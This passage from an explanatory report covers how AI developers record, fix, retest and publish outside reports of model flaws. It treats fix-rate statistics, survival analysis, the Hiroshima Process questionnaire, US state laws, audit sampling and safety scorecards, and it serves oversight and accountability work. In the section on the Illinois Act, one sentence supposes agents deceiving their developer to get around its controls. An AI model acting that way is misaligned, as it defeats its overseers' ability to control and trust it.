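The second claim is the most misleading, since most readers would assume that a retested fix had passed. The third is the safest, although it probably understates the developer's success. Between 9 and 15 of the 24 flaws (37.5 to 62.5 per cent) are fixed, depending on how many of the six untested fixes work. If the untested fixes fail as often as the tested ones, the figure is about 56 per cent. But 3 failures among 12 tested fixes are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 9 to 53 per cent, so the developer should test the other six.

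All three claims also leave out the 16 reports that staff could not reproduce. Some were probably mistaken, but others may describe real flaws that rarely appear. Confirmed fixes fall to 22.5 per cent when measured against all 40 reports. The developer can avoid arguments over the right denominator by publishing all five counts: 40 received, 24 reproduced, 18 marked fixed, 12 retested and 9 passed. It should also reopen the three cases that failed retesting, which would reduce the number marked fixed to 15.

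### Counting reports that are still open

Developers can make their repairs look faster than they are by leaving out reports of problems they have not fixed.

| Time from report to fix | Reproduced reports |
|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 5 |
| 8 to 30 days | 7 |
| 31 to 90 days | 6 |
| Still open after 90 days | 6 |

The median time to fix for the 18 reports marked fixed is 15 days. With the six open reports included, the median is the midpoint between the 12th and 13th fastest of the 24. If those two took 28 and 35 days, the median is about 32 days, roughly twice as long. If the developer counts only fixes that passed a retest, fewer than half of the flaws are fixed, so it can say only that the median is more than 90 days.

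A median that covers only fixed reports also discourages staff from fixing old flaws. If they fixed one of the six that are still open, the published figure would get slightly worse.

In practice, open reports have different ages, and it would be unfair to treat one that arrived last week as a slow repair. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends before every patient's outcome is known. They use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each case for as long as anyone has observed it. The share of reports still open after *t* days is

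*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) for every day up to *t* on which a fix arrived,

where *d* is the number of reports fixed at that age and *n* is the number that were still open just before it and have been observed for at least that long.

For example, a developer might have eight reports. Staff fixed four of them after 4, 10, 20 and 30 days. The other four have been open for 6, 25, 50 and 60 days.

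| Age in days | Open and observed (*n*) | Fixed (*d*) | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 58.3% |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 38.9% |

The share first drops below half at 30 days, so the median is 30 days. Counting only the four fixed reports would give a median of 15 days. The method assumes that recent reports are about as hard to fix as older ones, which may not be true after a new product launch.

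The developer should measure the time to fix a flaw from when the report arrives, even if nobody reads it for a week, until the fix passes its retest in the released product. It should give separate figures for serious flaws and state the age of the oldest open one, because dozens of quick repairs can make the overall figures look good even when a dangerous flaw has been open for a year.

### What developers publish

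| Publication | What it usually contains | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Security advisory | One flaw, the affected versions and the remedy | How many other reports the developer received |
| System card section on outside testing | Who tested the model before release, and their main findings | What the developer did about each finding; reports made after release |
| Disclosure dashboard | Running totals of reports and fixes | Details of most cases |
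| Hiroshima Process report | A description of the company's procedures | Results |

Advisories and system cards can give good evidence about particular cases. A system card can also list the recommendations a developer received and say which ones it rejected, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. A dashboard is better for judging a developer's overall record because it includes the cases that went badly.

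Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the vulnerabilities it finds in other people's software. In June 2026 the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, wrote that the dashboard listed 1,596 vulnerabilities reported across 281 projects, of which maintainers had patched 97, or about 6 per cent. Only 27 of the 1,611 entries gave details. The totals showed how far repairs lagged behind discoveries, which individual advisories would not have shown.

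Developers could use the same format for reports about their own models. This would take more courage, since the patch rate on Anthropic's dashboard is low mostly because so few people maintain open-source software, while a low rate for Claude would reflect poorly on Anthropic itself.

### The Hiroshima Process questions

The Hiroshima AI Process began in 2023 under Japan's G7 presidency and produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the accompanying reporting scheme. According to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the scheme started in February 2025, and its first round produced 25 reports, which anyone can read online. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (OECD (2025)).

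The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, covers outside input in several places:

- "Is external independent expertise leveraged for the identification, assessment, and evaluation of risks", and if so, how?
- Does the organisation have "mechanisms to receive reports of risks, incidents or vulnerabilities by third parties"?
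- "What is your organization's vulnerability management process?"
- "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?"
- "Are steps taken to address reported incidents documented and maintained internally?"

These questions are sensible, but a company can answer all of them with grade 1 evidence. The questionnaire has no questions about how many reports arrived, how many led to a change or how long the changes took. Companies confirm the accuracy of their own answers when they submit the form.

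The developer with 40 reports could answer the question about vulnerability management in two ways:

- "We have a robust process for assessing and fixing vulnerabilities, and we work closely with outside researchers."
- "We received 40 reports in the period and reproduced 24. Nine fixes passed a retest and three failed. Six have not had a retest, and six flaws are still open."

Both answers are true, but the first could come from almost any company, including one that ignores the reports it receives. A reader could compare the second with next year's answer, and an auditor could check it against the log. Readers can test any published answer by asking whether it would have to change if the company stopped acting on reports.

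The OECD's own summary of the first round found "increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate and mitigate risks", but it also doesn't cover how well those methods worked. The OECD (2026) launched a streamlined second version in May to attract more small and medium-sized companies. That may well work, but the OECD could make the reports more useful by asking for the five counts from the log. Companies already need those numbers to manage the work, so supplying them would take little extra effort.

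### What state law requires

Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The table covers the duties most relevant to outside reports.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
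| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how third parties were involved. They may do this in a system card (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also give the public a way to report incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

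New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The state will enforce the law from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Developers' reports are exempt from public records requests, but the state will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2028 (PolicyRisk, *New York S 8828*).

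The law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. A July 2025 draft of California's bill would have required annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow (California Assembly's *SB 53*). The final law has no audit requirement. Illinois became the first state to adopt one when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

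The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The main rules are:

- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
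- The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the method.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.
- Wherever the developer redacts something, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

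An auditor may still never look at the log of outside reports, because the audit covers the part of the Act on safety frameworks and transparency reports, and incident reporting is in a different part. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, covering mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage. The Hugging Face breach caused no known injuries, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

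The audit can cover the log when the auditor needs it to check the developer's own promises. The Act requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which must explain how it reduces catastrophic risks and uses third parties to assess them. An auditor can check whether a developer kept a promise to retest every serious safeguard flaw within 30 days, but can't check a general statement that it "values external feedback". This gives developers a reason to promise less, particularly as failing to follow the framework can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Customers can counter this by asking for specific commitments in their contracts.

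### How an auditor would check the log

The Illinois Act does not specify how many cases an auditor should examine. An auditor with 40 reports can read them all. The email company received 300 in three months and could receive 1,200 a year, so its auditor would need a sample. If 5 per cent of the records contained a serious error, a random sample of 60 would have about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them (0.95⁶⁰). Finding no serious errors in such a sample is therefore reasonable evidence that the serious error rate is below 5 per cent.

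In addition to the random sample, the auditor should check cases where mistakes would do the most harm. These include all critical flaws, as well as extra reports that staff closed as "could not reproduce" or "out of scope", because those reports have no fix or retest that could reveal a wrong decision.

The auditor then has to follow cases in both directions.

The auditor starts with evidence that the team did not select, such as the mail server's records, the bounty platform's own list, public posts and copies kept by reporters. For each report, the auditor checks that it appears in the log and follows it through the grade, decision, change and retest. If 4 out of 50 reports are absent from the log, the log is probably missing between 3 and 19 per cent of all reports.

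The auditor picks cases marked "confirmed fixed" and traces each one back to the retest results, the released change and the original message. This catches unsupported claims, such as when nobody ran the retest or it used an old version of the product. The auditor should also pick some recent changes to safeguards and ask what prompted them. If there is no record of what prompted a change, staff may have handled a serious report informally.

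An auditor who starts only from the log will never find a report that staff did not log, and one who starts only from the inbox may not notice that a recorded fix was never made.

Complete documents can also be wrong, so the auditor should repeat a few retests on the released product, with enough attempts to detect a failure, and phone some of the reporters. A reporter can quickly say whether the company told her the result and whether she agrees that the flaw is gone.

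### How outsiders score developers

Most people never see a developer's log, so they may turn to public scorecards. One is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In July, the institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public documents and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. The table shows the overall grades and those for the three areas most relevant to handling outside reports.

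| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
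| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The top companies earned higher grades for sharing information than for other areas. The panel ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because it used outside testing in varied ways. The panel also found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

Small differences in letter grades mean little. OpenAI missed the Future of Life Institute's 2.3 boundary for a C+ by 0.02 points, so its drop from a C+ in the previous edition may reflect a tiny change in score. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

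The index also relies heavily on what companies choose to publish. A developer with an excellent private log gets little credit unless it describes the log in the survey. A developer with good documents but poor follow-up may score too well. For example, the institute lists as progress that Meta's bug bounties cover catastrophic risks, but this shows only that a programme exists, not that Meta fixes what people report. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

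The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the suspension of Fable 5, the Hugging Face breach and the new programmes for embedded evaluators. Its grades are therefore a poor guide to how companies handled any of these.

A second scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only what companies disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The researchers changed their criteria and added companies in 2025, which may explain part of the fall. They found that companies disclose less about several subjects, including the use and effects of their models after release, which is when most outside reports arrive.

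### Why records stay thin

Fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from documenting how they handled a flaw. A record showing that a company learned of a serious flaw in March and left it open until October would help someone harmed in June sue the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a 2024 warning from legal scholars that documenting risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also point to SB 3444, a separate Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI testified for it in April 2026 but withdrew its support after public criticism, while Anthropic opposed it from the start.

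A company may reasonably fear that its records will be used against it in court, but keeping no record gives weak protection. The person who reported the problem still has her copy of the message, and the company would have nothing to show that it took her seriously. A record showing that the company promptly graded the report, fixed the problem and retested the system can help its defence. A record does the most damage when the company knew about a danger and did nothing, and in that case the injured person arguably should have the evidence.

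Companies can reduce the risk by recording only dated facts in the log and keeping lawyers' advice in a separate file. Lawmakers can also help. The Illinois Act exempts incident reports and unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, and does not punish statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Individuals cannot sue under the Act, but it does not change other laws, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary lawsuit and ask for the company's own records.

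If a confidentiality agreement stops a reporter from telling anyone else that a fix worked, the developer cannot offer her confirmation as grade 6 evidence. The developer could let every reporter publish a short statement after the report is closed, giving the general type of flaw, the dates and whether the fix worked when the reporter tried it. None of this would help an attacker. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would also report, across the industry, how often people find jailbreaks in each model and how severe they are.

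Attackers could use a detailed public log of unfixed flaws as a list of targets. Aggregate statistics avoid most of this risk. The Atlantic Council argues that Anthropic could release combined, anonymised figures on the types of vulnerability it finds, and on its dealings with maintainers, without breaking the usual 90 days of secrecy.

Even totals can reveal too much when the numbers are small. If a developer reports "one critical biological jailbreak open in model X", attackers learn that there is one worth looking for. To avoid this, the developer can combine several models or kinds of flaw in one figure, or publish each quarter's numbers three months late. An auditor or regulator could see the details in the meantime.

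A delay also gives a developer time to alter its log before anyone reads it. The developer can rule this out by publishing a checksum of the complete log every month, which would expose any later change to an old entry without revealing the log's contents. An auditor would still have to check the entries against the original messages and test results, because a checksum cannot show that an entry was true when staff wrote it.
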